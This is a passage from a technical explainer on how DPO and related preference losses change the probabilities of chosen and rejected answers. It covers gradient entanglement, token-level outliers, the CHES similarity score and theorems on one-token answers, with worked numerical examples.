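Huang and colleagues argue that the loss of probability makes the model rely less on the image and more on habits of language, so it reports things that aren't there. On POPE, which tests whether a model names objects that are absent from an image, the larger of two InternVL3 models got worse under DPO, falling from 88.48 to 86.89. But the curves only weakly support this explanation, because the average chosen answer gained probability overall. The same model also improved on a test of instruction following, from 0.480 to 0.500. Some chosen answers may have fallen below their starting probability without showing up in the average, but outsiders can't check because the data belongs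 to SenseTime.

The paper's alternative loss weakens the push on the rejected answer once the margin is large enough. Training with it ended with chosen answers at an implicit reward of about +10 and rejected answers at about −20, a margin of about 30, compared with 27 for DPO. The margins are similar, but the chosen answers in the two runs differ by 8 in implicit reward, or 80 in log-probability, so the margin alone is a poor measure of how the chosen answers' probability changed.

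### A few tokens that account for much of the fall

A fall of 20 in an answer's log-probability could come from a small change at every token or a very large change at one. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined which happens. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and computed how much the log-probability of each token in a set of answers had changed from the reference.

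In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction under DPO. The largest fall within an answer, though, was typically around 10. For the other two models, the paper gives enough detail to work out how much of the fall comes from the tokens that fell most:

| Under DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens examined | 58,655 | 55,261 |
| Average change per token | −0.30 | −0.16 |
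| Share of tokens that fell by more than 2 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Average change of those tokens | −4.09 | −5.90 |
| Their share of the total net fall | 68% | 68% |

The last row is the number of outlier tokens times their average change, divided by the same product for all tokens. It somewhat overstates how concentrated the fall is, because rises on other tokens cancel some of the falls and shrink the net total. If the changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the lowest 4.9% or 1.8% of tokens would still have accounted for about 40% of the net fall. The actual share is well above that, so the method of calculation doesn't fully explain the concentration.

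Many of these tokens look ordinary. In Mistral, just over half are words or pieces of words that the researchers classed as fragments, and the rest include full stops, line breaks and words like "the". In OLMo, almost a fifth are line breaks, and some are the marker that ends a text. Part of the fall may come from the model learning to format its answers differently or to stop at a different point. But the log-probability of one OLMo token fell by 57, which is enough on its own to make the text containing it about $10^{25}$ times less likely.

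Im and colleagues offer this as the reason DPO can improve a model's writing while making good answers less likely. Suppose the log-probability of one token in a 200-token answer falls by 10 and the others stay the same. That exact answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but the displacement would be benign if a version with a different word at that point were just as good and much more likely.

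The quality measurements are broadly consistent with the idea. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against GPT-4's, DPO raised Mistral's length-corrected win rate from 18.2% to 23.7% and OLMo's from 4.5% to 9.0%. It also lowered average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, by 2.8 points for Mistral and 1.6 for OLMo. Nobody has shown that the outlier tokens caused either change. Changing a single token can also be harmful, since it can turn a "No" into a "Yes".

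### What training curves leave out

A training curve shows whether particular texts became more or less likely, and by how much. This is enough to refute the belief that DPO always makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The size of a fall is a poor guide to whether the model got worse. Im and colleagues also trained models with a modified version of DPO, which adds a term meant to keep the total probability of the two answers steady. In the token measurements, the average change was −0.48 for Mistral and −0.38 for OLMo. These falls were larger than under ordinary DPO, but the length-corrected win rates were higher, at 25.5% and 9.9%. The comparison is imperfect because the runs used different training settings.

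*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that how often a model ranks a pair of answers correctly depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so high ranking accuracy doesn't establish that the model now writes better answers.

The most important omission is where the lost probability went. Listing every possible answer is impossible for a language model but feasible for a small enough toy model. Yan, Miao and colleagues (*3D-Properties*, 2025) built a three-layer network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Eight of the responses appear in the preference data and start with a probability of 0.12 each. The other two never appear in the data and share the remaining 0.04.

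Under DPO, the chosen responses first became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. Later the chosen responses also became less likely, and the two responses absent from the data became more likely. Those two are numbered options in this network, but in a language model the responses that gain probability could be paraphrases of the chosen answer, nonsense or dangerous instructions. Plotting the probabilities of only the chosen and rejected answers wouldn't show which.

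The shape of a probability curve isn't enough to identify its cause. In Yan and colleagues' small network, the probability of the chosen responses rose and then declined, as Huang and colleagues also found in InternVL3. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to words that the chosen and rejected answers share, because penalizing a word in the rejected answer also suppresses it in the chosen one. That may well be right for their data, but the same pattern appeared in the small network, where each response is a single option with no words to share.

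## The gradient calculation that links the two answers

The same calculation explains why imitation training makes bad answers more likely and why DPO makes good answers less likely. It estimates how much a single training step changes an answer's log-probability.

Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and $g_l$ for that of the rejected answer's (the letters stand for winner and loser):

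$$g_w = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x), \qquad g_l = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

If a training step changes the parameters by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, an answer's log-probability changes by approximately the dot product of the log-probability's gradient with $\Delta\theta$. This first-order approximation treats the log-probability as linear over the step.

### A step on the good answer alone

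The imitation loss is the chosen answer's negative log-probability, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta g_w$. The two answers then change by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta \|g_w\|^2, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

The squared norm $\|g_w\|^2$ can't be negative, so the chosen answer becomes more likely. The gradient inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ can have either sign. When it is positive, the parameter changes that make the chosen answer more likely also, on balance, make the rejected answer more likely.

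For example, suppose the squared gradient norms are 4 for the chosen answer and 9 for the rejected one, the inner product of the two gradients is 5, and the learning rate is 0.01. A training step on only the chosen answer then raises its log-probability by 0.04 and the rejected answer's by 0.05.

In real models the inner product is usually positive. *Gradient-Gated DPO* attributes this to the prompt and vocabulary representations that the two answers share. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the two gradients typically point in broadly similar directions during preference training.

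### A DPO step

The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}))$, and the gradient of the margin $m_\theta$ is $g_w - g_l$. By the chain rule, a step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The part of the step that comes from $-g_l$ is the negative gradient, which pushes the rejected answer down. Taking the dot product of the whole step with each answer's gradient gives the changes that Yuan and colleagues derive:

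$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

They call this gradient entanglement, because each answer's change depends on the other answer's gradient. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the margin changes by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. A small enough step on a pair therefore widens that pair's margin, but the individual answers can move in three ways:

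| Gradient inner product | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller than both squared norms | Up | Down |
| Larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, smaller than $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | Down | Down |
| Larger than $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$, smaller than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | Up | Up |

In the remaining combination, the chosen answer would become less likely and the rejected one more likely, which would narrow the margin. This would require an inner product larger than both squared norms, which is impossible for any two vectors.

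Here is the earlier example under both kinds of training, then the same example with the two norms swapped. The DPO rows use $C = 0.01$.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared norms 4 and 9, imitation | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Squared norms 4 and 9, DPO | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Squared norms 9 and 4, imitation | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Squared norms 9 and 4, DPO | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.03 |

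DPO can lower the probability of the answer it is meant to favour, as happens in a model with only two parameters where $g_w = (2, 0)$ and $g_l \approx (2.5, 1.66)$. These gradients have the norms and inner product of the first example. Only the first parameter affects the chosen answer. The chosen answer's gradient pushes that parameter up with strength 2, but the negative gradient pushes it down with strength 2.5, so the parameter falls and the chosen answer becomes less likely.

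The table also links the two kinds of training. An imitation step changes the margin by $\eta(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle)$, and the same expression in brackets determines how DPO changes the probability of the chosen answer. So, to first order, DPO's use of the rejected answer as a negative example makes the chosen answer less likely on exactly those pairs where imitation would narrow the margin by raising the rejected answer more than the chosen one.

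Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected answer's gradient often has the larger norm, which makes the probabilities of both answers more likely to fall together than to rise together. Earlier imitation training might contribute to this, because a model that already predicts the chosen answers well tends to have smaller gradients on them. That would fit with Rafailov and colleagues' finding that the likelihood of chosen answers fell more under DPO when the model had first learned to imitate them.

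The factor $C$ scales both changes equally. It shrinks as the margin grows, which slows training on the pair without changing the direction in which either answer moves. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin gain of 20 reduces the $\sigma$ term from 0.5 to 0.12. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on models that process both images and text, argues that this slowdown is often too weak. According to the paper, rejected answers to which the model already assigns fairly low probability can still produce damaging updates when the $\sigma$ term is between about 0.01 and 0.2.

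### Weighting the two answers differently

DPO gives the two gradients equal weight, but other losses don't. Yuan and colleagues write the step for a wide family of losses as $\Delta\theta = \eta(d_w g_w - d_l g_l)$, where the loss determines the two weights. The changes become

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\left(d_w\|g_w\|^2 - d_l\langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta\left(d_w\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - d_l\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

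Imitation is the case $d_l = 0$, and DPO is the case $d_w = d_l$. When the inner product and both weights are positive, the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls only if

$$\frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2} < \frac{d_w}{d_l} < \frac{\|g_l\|^2}{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}$$

In the first example these limits are 5/4 = 1.25 and 9/5 = 1.8. With $d_l = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, different values of $d_w$ have the following effects:

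| $d_w/d_l$ | Chosen | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (DPO) | −0.010 | −0.040 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −0.028 |
| 1.5 | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| 1.8 | +0.022 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.030 | +0.010 |

Too little weight on the good answer lets it sink with the bad one, and too much lifts the bad one with it.

Chen and colleagues call the range between the limits the disentanglement band. Its width depends on the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their norms. In the example this is 5/6, or about 0.83. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower one is 1 divided by the square of the cosine, which is 1.44 here. A cosine of 0.5 would give a ratio of 4, but a cosine of 0.99 would give only 1.02, so almost any choice of weights would move both answers in the same direction.

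Swapping the norms moves the range to between 0.56 and 0.8. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low for the original pair and too high for the swapped one, and no fixed ratio works for both. This is a problem for any attempt to solve entanglement with one weight for a whole dataset.

### How the ratio differs between losses

SimPO is a preference loss that divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so its ratio $d_w/d_l$ is the rejected answer's length divided by the chosen one's. In the first example, SimPO would separate the answers if the rejected one were between 25% and 80% longer than the chosen one. Longer answers tend to have larger gradients because their log-probabilities are sums over more tokens, so dividing by length can offset a difference in gradient norms. When the answers have similar lengths, the ratio is close to 1 and SimPO has much the same problem as DPO. In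 Yuan and colleagues' experiments with SimPO on Reddit summaries, the average log-probability per token fell for both chosen and rejected summaries.

SPPO instead gives each answer its own target. In the simplified form that Yuan and colleagues analyse, the loss is $(\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - B)^2 + (\log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + B)^2$, where $B$ is a large constant. The ratio is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{B - \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{B + \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}$$

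Log-probabilities are negative, so this ratio is greater than 1. With $B = 1000$ and both log-probabilities at −150, it is 1150/850, or about 1.35, which is inside the range for the first example. This makes it easier for the chosen answer to rise and harder for the rejected one to fall, which is consistent with the separation that Yuan and colleagues observed under SPPO. But the explanation depends on using plain log-probabilities. If the loss used each log-probability relative to a reference model, both values would start at zero and the ratio would start at 1, as in DPO.

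An NLL term on the chosen answer increases $d_w$ and leaves $d_l$ alone. In CPO, which adds such a term with weight $\lambda$ to a DPO-like loss without a reference model, the ratio is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)}$$

The denominator shrinks as the margin grows, so the ratio rises during training. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.025$, the ratio is 1.5 at a margin of zero. If the gradients stayed as they are in the first example, the ratio would pass the upper limit of 1.8 at a margin of about 8, and from then on both answers would become more likely. At a margin of 20, the ratio would be about 3.1. An imitation term that is well balanced at the start can therefore become too strong later, even if its weight stays the same.

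SLiC-HF and RRHF make this switch more abruptly because their margin terms turn off once the margin passes a threshold. Only the imitation term is then left, and the rejected answer's probability rises if the inner product is positive. DPOP instead gives the chosen answer extra weight only while that answer's probability is below its reference value, and otherwise has the same ratio as DPO.

Weakening the negative gradient has a similar effect to strengthening imitation. The loss in *Gradient-Gated DPO* can shrink the gradient on the rejected answer, which lowers $d_l$ and raises the ratio. The paper points out that the rejected answer may then become more likely, because the chosen answer's gradient still raises the rejected answer's probability as strongly as before.

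Chen and colleagues compared the ratio with the training curves. On Pythia-2.8B, DPO often lowered the probability of both answers, while CPO could drift towards raising both. CPO's gradients had relatively low cosine similarity, so the range was wide, but its ratio often reached or passed the upper limit. The DIL-BCE loss, which sets each answer's weight from that answer's own log-probability relative to the reference, kept the ratio well inside the range and tended to separate the answers. DDRO also has a separate term for each answer, but its ratio still left the range on Pythia-2.8B, so separate terms aren't always enough. The range follows mathematically from the small-step formula, so the agreement between the ratio and the curves is mainly evidence that the formula is accurate enough to be useful in these runs.

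### What goes into the inner product

An inner product over billions of parameters is hard to interpret. Ren and Sutherland split the effect of a training step into three parts that are easier to understand. For a single next-token prediction, let $u$ be the context the model trains on and $o$ the context in which somebody observes the result. The change in the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens after $o$ is approximately

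$$\Delta \log p_o \approx -\eta\, A_o\, K_{ou}\, G_u$$

The error signal $G_u = p_u - e_y$ is the model's current probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. It is large when the model is far from giving the correct token all the probability. The kernel $K_{ou} = J_o J_u^\top$ measures how similar contexts $o$ and $u$ are to the model, where $J_o$ and $J_u$ contain the gradients of every token's score in each context. It determines how a correction in $u$ changes the scores in $o$. The normalization $A_o = I - \mathbf{1}p_o^\top$ subtracts the average score change, weighted by the current probabilities, because raising every score equally would leave the probabilities unchanged.

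Return to the prompt "What is 7 + 5?" and a training step on "12" after "It is". Treat all tokens other than "12" and "13" as a single token, and suppose the kernel passes on the full correction in the same context and half of it after "Seven plus five is". The last column for each context shows the change in log-probability as a multiple of the learning rate:

| Next token | Probability after "It is" | Change | Probability after "Seven plus five is" | Change |
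| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "12" | 0.6 | +0.26 | 0.3 | +0.205 |
| "13" | 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.4 | −0.045 |
| Anything else | 0.3 | −0.44 | 0.3 | −0.145 |

Training also makes the correct number more likely in the second context, although the model never trained on that context. The wrong number becomes less likely, but by much less than in the first context. An answer such as "Seven plus five is 13" could therefore still become more likely overall if the probabilities of its other tokens rise enough.

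The same approach works for whole answers. During training, the model predicts each token of a recorded text from the recorded tokens before it, so the effect on an answer is a sum over positions. In terms of the two gradients,

$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle = \sum_{j}\sum_{k}\,(e_{y^-_j} - p_j)^\top K_{jk}\,(e_{y^+_k} - p_k)$$

where $j$ runs over positions in the rejected answer and $k$ over positions in the chosen one. The inner product is therefore a total over every pair of positions, and a positive total can include many negative terms. For DPO, Ren and Sutherland subtract the corresponding sum for the rejected answer, which leads back to the formulas above.

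### Why similar answers rise and then fall

The decomposition shows a gap in Ren and Sutherland's explanation of why similar answers become more likely and then less likely during imitation training. If every entry of the error signal halved and nothing else changed, the effect on a similar answer would halve but not change sign. The effect can reverse only if some parts of the error shrink faster than others, or if the kernel or the normalization changes.

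Ren describes a small experiment in which different errors do shrink at different speeds. He trained a four-layer network to sort artificial data points into three classes and tracked its predictions for individual points. The prediction for a mislabelled point first moved towards the point's true class, then turned towards the wrong label. Early in training, the correctly labelled neighbours have errors of similar size and outnumber the mislabelled point, so they have more influence on its prediction. The network soon learns the neighbours and their errors shrink, but the mislabelled point's error is still large and becomes the stronger influence.

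The positions in a training answer could play a similar role. Suppose the tokens that reflect a shared tone and format contribute +10 to the inner product with a similar answer, and the tokens specific to the training answer contribute −3. The total is +7, so the similar answer becomes more likely. The model learns the common format quickly, so later the contributions might be +0.5 and −2. The total is then −1.5, and the similar answer becomes less likely. This is a plausible account of the curves, but Ren and Sutherland infer the opposing pressures from average log-probabilities and don't measure these contributions separately.

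The formula also implies a limit to the general downward push on everything the model doesn't train on. The push passes through the kernel just as the pull does, so if the kernel were zero in some context, the predictions there wouldn't change. Scrambled words can still lose probability because they follow the same prompt as the training answer. Their first token competes directly with the answer's first token, and their later contexts may still have something in common with the answer's.

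Ren's account relies on the kernel staying fairly stable during training, at least in which examples influence each other most. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the kernel's size changed a lot during training, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed relatively stable after about the first 30 passes through the data. A language model's kernel covers far more contexts, so it's less clear how far this stability extends.

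### Where the approximation fails

The formulas ignore terms proportional to the square of the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate doubles the estimated change but quadruples the leading part of the error. Ren argues that these terms are negligible for one small step but acknowledges that they can matter over a long training run.

Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to label short statements as positive or negative. When the same words followed the correct and incorrect labels, the chosen answer became less likely, even though the measured gradients met the condition for it to become more likely. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose, even in this simple case. Whatever the reason, the condition doesn't reliably predict the direction of a whole training run.

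The gradients also change as the model learns. The probabilities of both answers in a pair can fall at first and diverge later, so a measurement taken at the start of training may not hold later.

Real training steps also combine many pairs, 32 at a time in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The change in each answer's log-probability then depends on the gradients of all the other answers in the batch as well as those of its own pair. Suppose a rejected answer's own pair would change its log-probability by −0.04, while each of the other 31 pairs contributes +0.002. The total is +0.022 before averaging, so the rejected answer becomes more likely even though its own pair pushes it down. A small enough batch step still lowers the average loss, but it no longer guarantees a wider margin for every pair, and an individual pair's margin can shrink.

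Most developers also train with Adam or a close variant rather than plain gradient descent. Adam scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients and carries over some movement from earlier steps. This can reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_w = (2, 0.1)$ and $g_l = (1, -3)$. The inner product is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, so a plain imitation step makes the rejected answer more likely. Adam's first step moves both parameters up by about the same amount, because its scaling largely removes differences in the size of the gradient entries. The rejected answer's probability then changes in proportion to 1 − 3 = −2, so it falls.

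## Why similar answers are linked, and where lost probability goes

The gradient inner product measures how strongly a training step on one answer changes the probability of another. A good and a bad answer to the same prompt usually have similar gradients, and the simplest explanation is that they share many of their words.

### Shared words under imitation

Yuan and colleagues built pairs of answers that illustrate this. The prompt is a short statement, such as "1 week to my Birthday!", and the model has to label its mood. The chosen answer is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement". The rejected answer has "negative" in place of "positive", and the other eight words are the same.

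Suppose a model trains by imitation on the chosen answer, and each word is one token. Each word in "It has a" follows the same text in both answers, so any probability it gains in the chosen answer, it also gains in the rejected one. The five words after the label follow texts that differ only in that label. The model never trains on "sentiment" after "It has a negative", but much of what it learns from the chosen answer carries over because the contexts are so similar.

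Here is the result with invented numbers, if the model already predicts "It has a" almost perfectly:

| Change in log-probability | Chosen ("positive") | Rejected ("negative") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It has a" | 0 | 0 |
| The label | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Five words after the label | 5 × 0.25 = +1.25 | 5 × 0.2 = +1.0 |
| Whole sentence | +1.55 | +0.6 |

The wrong sentence becomes about 1.8 times as likely because, as with "It is 13" earlier, it shares phrasing with the right one. But at the only position where the sentences differ, the model now favours the right word over the wrong one about twice as strongly as before. After starting an answer with "It has a", it writes "negative" a third less often.

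The size of this effect depends on how well the model already predicts the shared words. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a version of DPO that weights each token of the rejected answer individually, measures the training signal on a token by adding up the absolute values of the pushes on all the scores. For a token with probability $p$, the sum is $2(1-p)$. A word with probability 0.99 therefore produces a signal of 0.02, and its log-probability can rise by at most 0.01. For a word with probability 0.3, the signal is 1.4 and the log-probability can rise by up to 1.2. Shared words therefore raise the probability of the wrong answer mostly while the phrasing is still new to the model, which fits the early rise that Ren and Sutherland measured.

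Shared words are only part of the explanation, because good and bad answers can be similar without having many words in common. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 6,615 multiple-choice questions, each paired with only its correct answer. The correct answers appeared to become more likely, but the model didn't sharply distinguish them from the most likely wrong answer. In one question, about what a flower can become, the options include "a fruit" and "a leaf". These share only the word "a", but both are short noun phrases about plants, so a model could easily treat them as similar.

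### What DPO does to the same words

DPO treats the words before the label differently. The chosen answer's gradient pushes "It has a" up, and the negative gradient pushes the same words down in the same contexts, so the two cancel exactly. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that this is a drawback for structured outputs in which the two answers are nearly identical, because DPO provides no direct signal to raise any shared words that imitation training has left with low probability.

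The chosen answer can lose probability on the words after the label. In *Smaug*, the paper that introduced the DPOP loss, Pal and colleagues (2024) observed that chosen answers became less likely under DPO when the two answers in each pair differed by only a few changes of wording (a small edit distance). Their analysis assumes that the shared words are at least as likely after the correct beginning as after the wrong one, and that no alternative to them is more likely after the correct beginning than after the wrong one. Yuan and colleagues make the same assumption and work out what happens at each position.

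Take one shared word after the label. Let $p_w$ be the model's next-token probabilities in the chosen answer and $p_l$ those in the rejected one, and let $e$ be the vector with 1 for the shared word and 0 for every other token. The chosen answer pushes the scores by $e - p_w$, and the rejected answer pushes them by $-(e - p_l)$. If both pushes act on the same scores, they add up to

$$(e - p_w) - (e - p_l) = p_l - p_w$$

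The term for the shared word cancels. Under the assumption, $p_l - p_w$ is zero or negative for the shared word and zero or positive for every other word. The combined push therefore makes the shared word less likely, even though it belongs to the chosen answer.

For two answers that differ in one word in the middle, the theorem gives these changes to the chosen answer's log-probability, as multiples of the step size:

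| Position in the chosen answer | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Before the differing word | 0 |
| At the differing word | $1 - p(\text{chosen word}) + p(\text{rejected word})$, a gain |
| At each shared word afterwards | $(e - p_w)\cdot(p_l - p_w)$, a loss or no change |

(The paper prints the two probabilities in the middle row with the opposite signs. This looks like a slip, since a word that already had probability 1 would then keep gaining, but it doesn't affect the direction of the change.)

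Suppose "positive" has probability 0.6 and "negative" 0.3. The chosen answer gains 0.7 at the label. If each of the five later words has probability 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", and a single alternative has the rest, each later word loses 0.02, so the whole answer still gains 0.6. If the later words instead have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, each loses 0.32, and the whole answer loses 0.9. The theorem gives the direction of change at each position, but the direction for the whole answer also depends on how many shared words follow the difference and how much less likely the wrong word makes them.

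After imitation training, it is plausible that the shared words are more likely after the correct beginning, because the model was trained on them in that position. But this may not hold for every word in every pair. If a shared word is more likely after the wrong beginning, the changes in its probability reverse sign. For example, if its probability is 0.8 after "positive" and 0.9 after "negative", the word gains 0.04 in the chosen answer and 0.02 in the rejected one. By the same argument, then, probability can rise in both answers or fall in both.

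The calculation also relies on adding both pushes to the same scores, as though "It has a positive" and "It has a negative" were one context. In a real model, only part of a correction carries over from one context to another. In the two examples where the chosen sentence's later words lost probability, those words would instead become more likely if less than half of the rejected answer's push carried over, because the chosen answer's own push would then be stronger. The shared-word explanation therefore needs an account of which contexts a model treats as alike.

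### Hidden embeddings and the CHES score

Razin and colleagues give such an account using a simplification called the unconstrained features model. They treat the hidden embedding of each context and the unembedding of each token as vectors that training can change freely. This keeps the last step of a language model but leaves out how the rest of the network computes the hidden embeddings.

In this simplified model, a training step raises a word's score in some context by adding a multiple of that context's hidden embedding to the word's unembedding. The word's score in any other context then changes by the same multiple of the inner product of the two contexts' hidden embeddings. Almost the whole correction carries over between "It has a positive" and "It has a negative" if their hidden embeddings are nearly the same, and none of it does if the embeddings are at right angles.

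Razin and colleagues then work out how a preference loss changes the log-probability of a chosen answer with many tokens. Write $h^+_k$ for the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen answer, and $h^-_k$ for the same thing in the rejected answer. Apart from some terms that involve the token unembeddings, the change is proportional to

$$\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'} \langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'} \langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'}\rangle$$

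The first sum runs over pairs of positions within the chosen answer, and the second over pairs with one position in each answer. Each coefficient $\alpha$ is the inner product of the error signals at the two positions, which depend on the words there, and always lies between −2 and 2. If the same word comes next at both positions and the model doesn't yet predict it well, the coefficient tends to be positive, because both errors point towards that word.

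The coefficients turned out to be mostly positive for the models and datasets that the researchers checked. They therefore replaced all of them with 1, which leaves a much simpler quantity, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2, \qquad H^+ = \sum_k h^+_k, \quad H^- = \sum_k h^-_k$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The score has the same form as the condition for a fall under DPO, with the summed hidden embeddings in place of the gradients. It also takes much less computation, because it requires only running the model over the dataset once, without computing gradients.

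The score depends a lot on the lengths of the answers. For Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback data, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of different answers were positive, so more tokens usually mean a larger sum. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, a chosen answer of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would have a score of 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. Swapping the lengths would give −7,500. Razin and colleagues therefore define a length-normalized version, which uses the average hidden embedding of each answer instead of the sum and would be zero in both cases.

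According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several groups have attributed likelihood displacement to pairs of similar answers but measured similarity in different ways. Edit distance compares the words in the answers and ignores how the model represents them. The CHES score compares the model's representations, but it sets every coefficient to 1, which discards the information about which words the answers contain. Two polite refusals that share few phrases have a large edit distance but could still have a high CHES score.

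The CHES score can't explain displacement between one-token answers such as "No" and "Never". The model predicts both from the prompt's hidden embedding, so $H^+$ and $H^-$ are equal and the score is always zero. Displacement then depends on the token unembeddings.

### Two theorems about one-token answers

Two of the papers prove different results for one-token answers, and both are correct because they make different assumptions about which parts of the model can change. Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO works as intended, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, while Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen answer can become less likely.

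In the first theorem, training changes only the model's last layer, and the hidden embedding $h$ stays frozen. The theorem also assumes that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, including the two answers. The gradients then satisfy

$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle = -\frac{1}{M}\|h\|^2, \qquad \|g_w\|^2 = \|g_l\|^2 = \frac{M-1}{M}\|h\|^2$$

The inner product is negative, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the other's. Imitation training on "Positive" can also only make "Negative" less likely in this setting, because the two answers compete for the same position and have no other words in common. The result extends to longer answers that differ only in their last word, but only for the prediction of that word.

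In the second theorem the hidden embedding can change too. Write $W_z$ for the unembedding of token $z$, and $\bar{W}$ for the average of all the unembeddings, weighted by the model's current probabilities. With some rearranging, the result is that a small DPO step changes the chosen token's log-probability in proportion to

$$\big(1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-)\big)\|h\|^2 \;+\; \langle W_{y^+} - \bar{W},\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

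where $\pi(y^+)$ and $\pi(y^-)$ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. The first term comes from changing the unembeddings and is never negative. The second comes from changing the hidden embedding and can have either sign. Freezing the hidden embedding removes the second term, and the chosen answer can't lose probability. Razin and colleagues prove this themselves, and without the assumption that the model starts with evenly spread probabilities.

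The hidden embedding moves in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, because that is the quickest way to widen the margin. But the same move changes the score of every other token as well. Here is an invented example with three tokens and vectors of two numbers. The unembeddings stay fixed, and DPO moves the hidden embedding from (1, 5) to (2, 5):

| Token | Unembedding | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
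| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No" (chosen) | (−1, 1) | 4 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.26 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−2, 1) | 3 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.04 |
| "Yes" | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.71 |

The first number in each unembedding acts as a scale from refusal to agreement. "Never" is further towards refusal than "No", so training raises "No" relative to "Never" by moving the model towards agreement. The margin between them grows from 1 to 2, which lowers the loss, but the model now outputs "Yes" 71% of the time.

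The same vectors show how imitation can raise a similar wrong answer even when the answers share no words. The table below gives the effect of a very small step from the starting point, again with fixed unembeddings, as a multiple of the step size:

| Change in log-probability | Imitation of "No" | DPO, "No" over "Never" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No" | +0.009 | −0.025 |
| "Never" | +0.034 | −1.025 |
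| "Yes" | −0.157 | +2.975 |

Imitation training on "No" moves the hidden embedding slightly towards refusal, which also makes "Never" more likely, and in this case raises its probability more than that of "No". DPO moves the embedding the other way to make "Never" less likely, which also lowers the probability of "No".

In real fine-tuning, both assumptions are false. Developers usually train more than the last layer, so the hidden embeddings do move, but they can't move freely because one network computes all of them. If the hidden embedding is long compared with the unembeddings, the first term dominates and the chosen answer becomes more likely anyway. The theorems therefore show that displacement is possible for one-token answers and that it requires the hidden embedding to change, but they don't show how common it is. In actual training runs with one-token answers, the chosen answer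 has sometimes become more likely and sometimes less likely.

### Which answers gain

The same analysis gives a rule for where the probability goes. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of every other token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every such token. The tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings point in the direction from the rejected token to the chosen one. In the example, this inner product is 2 for "Yes".

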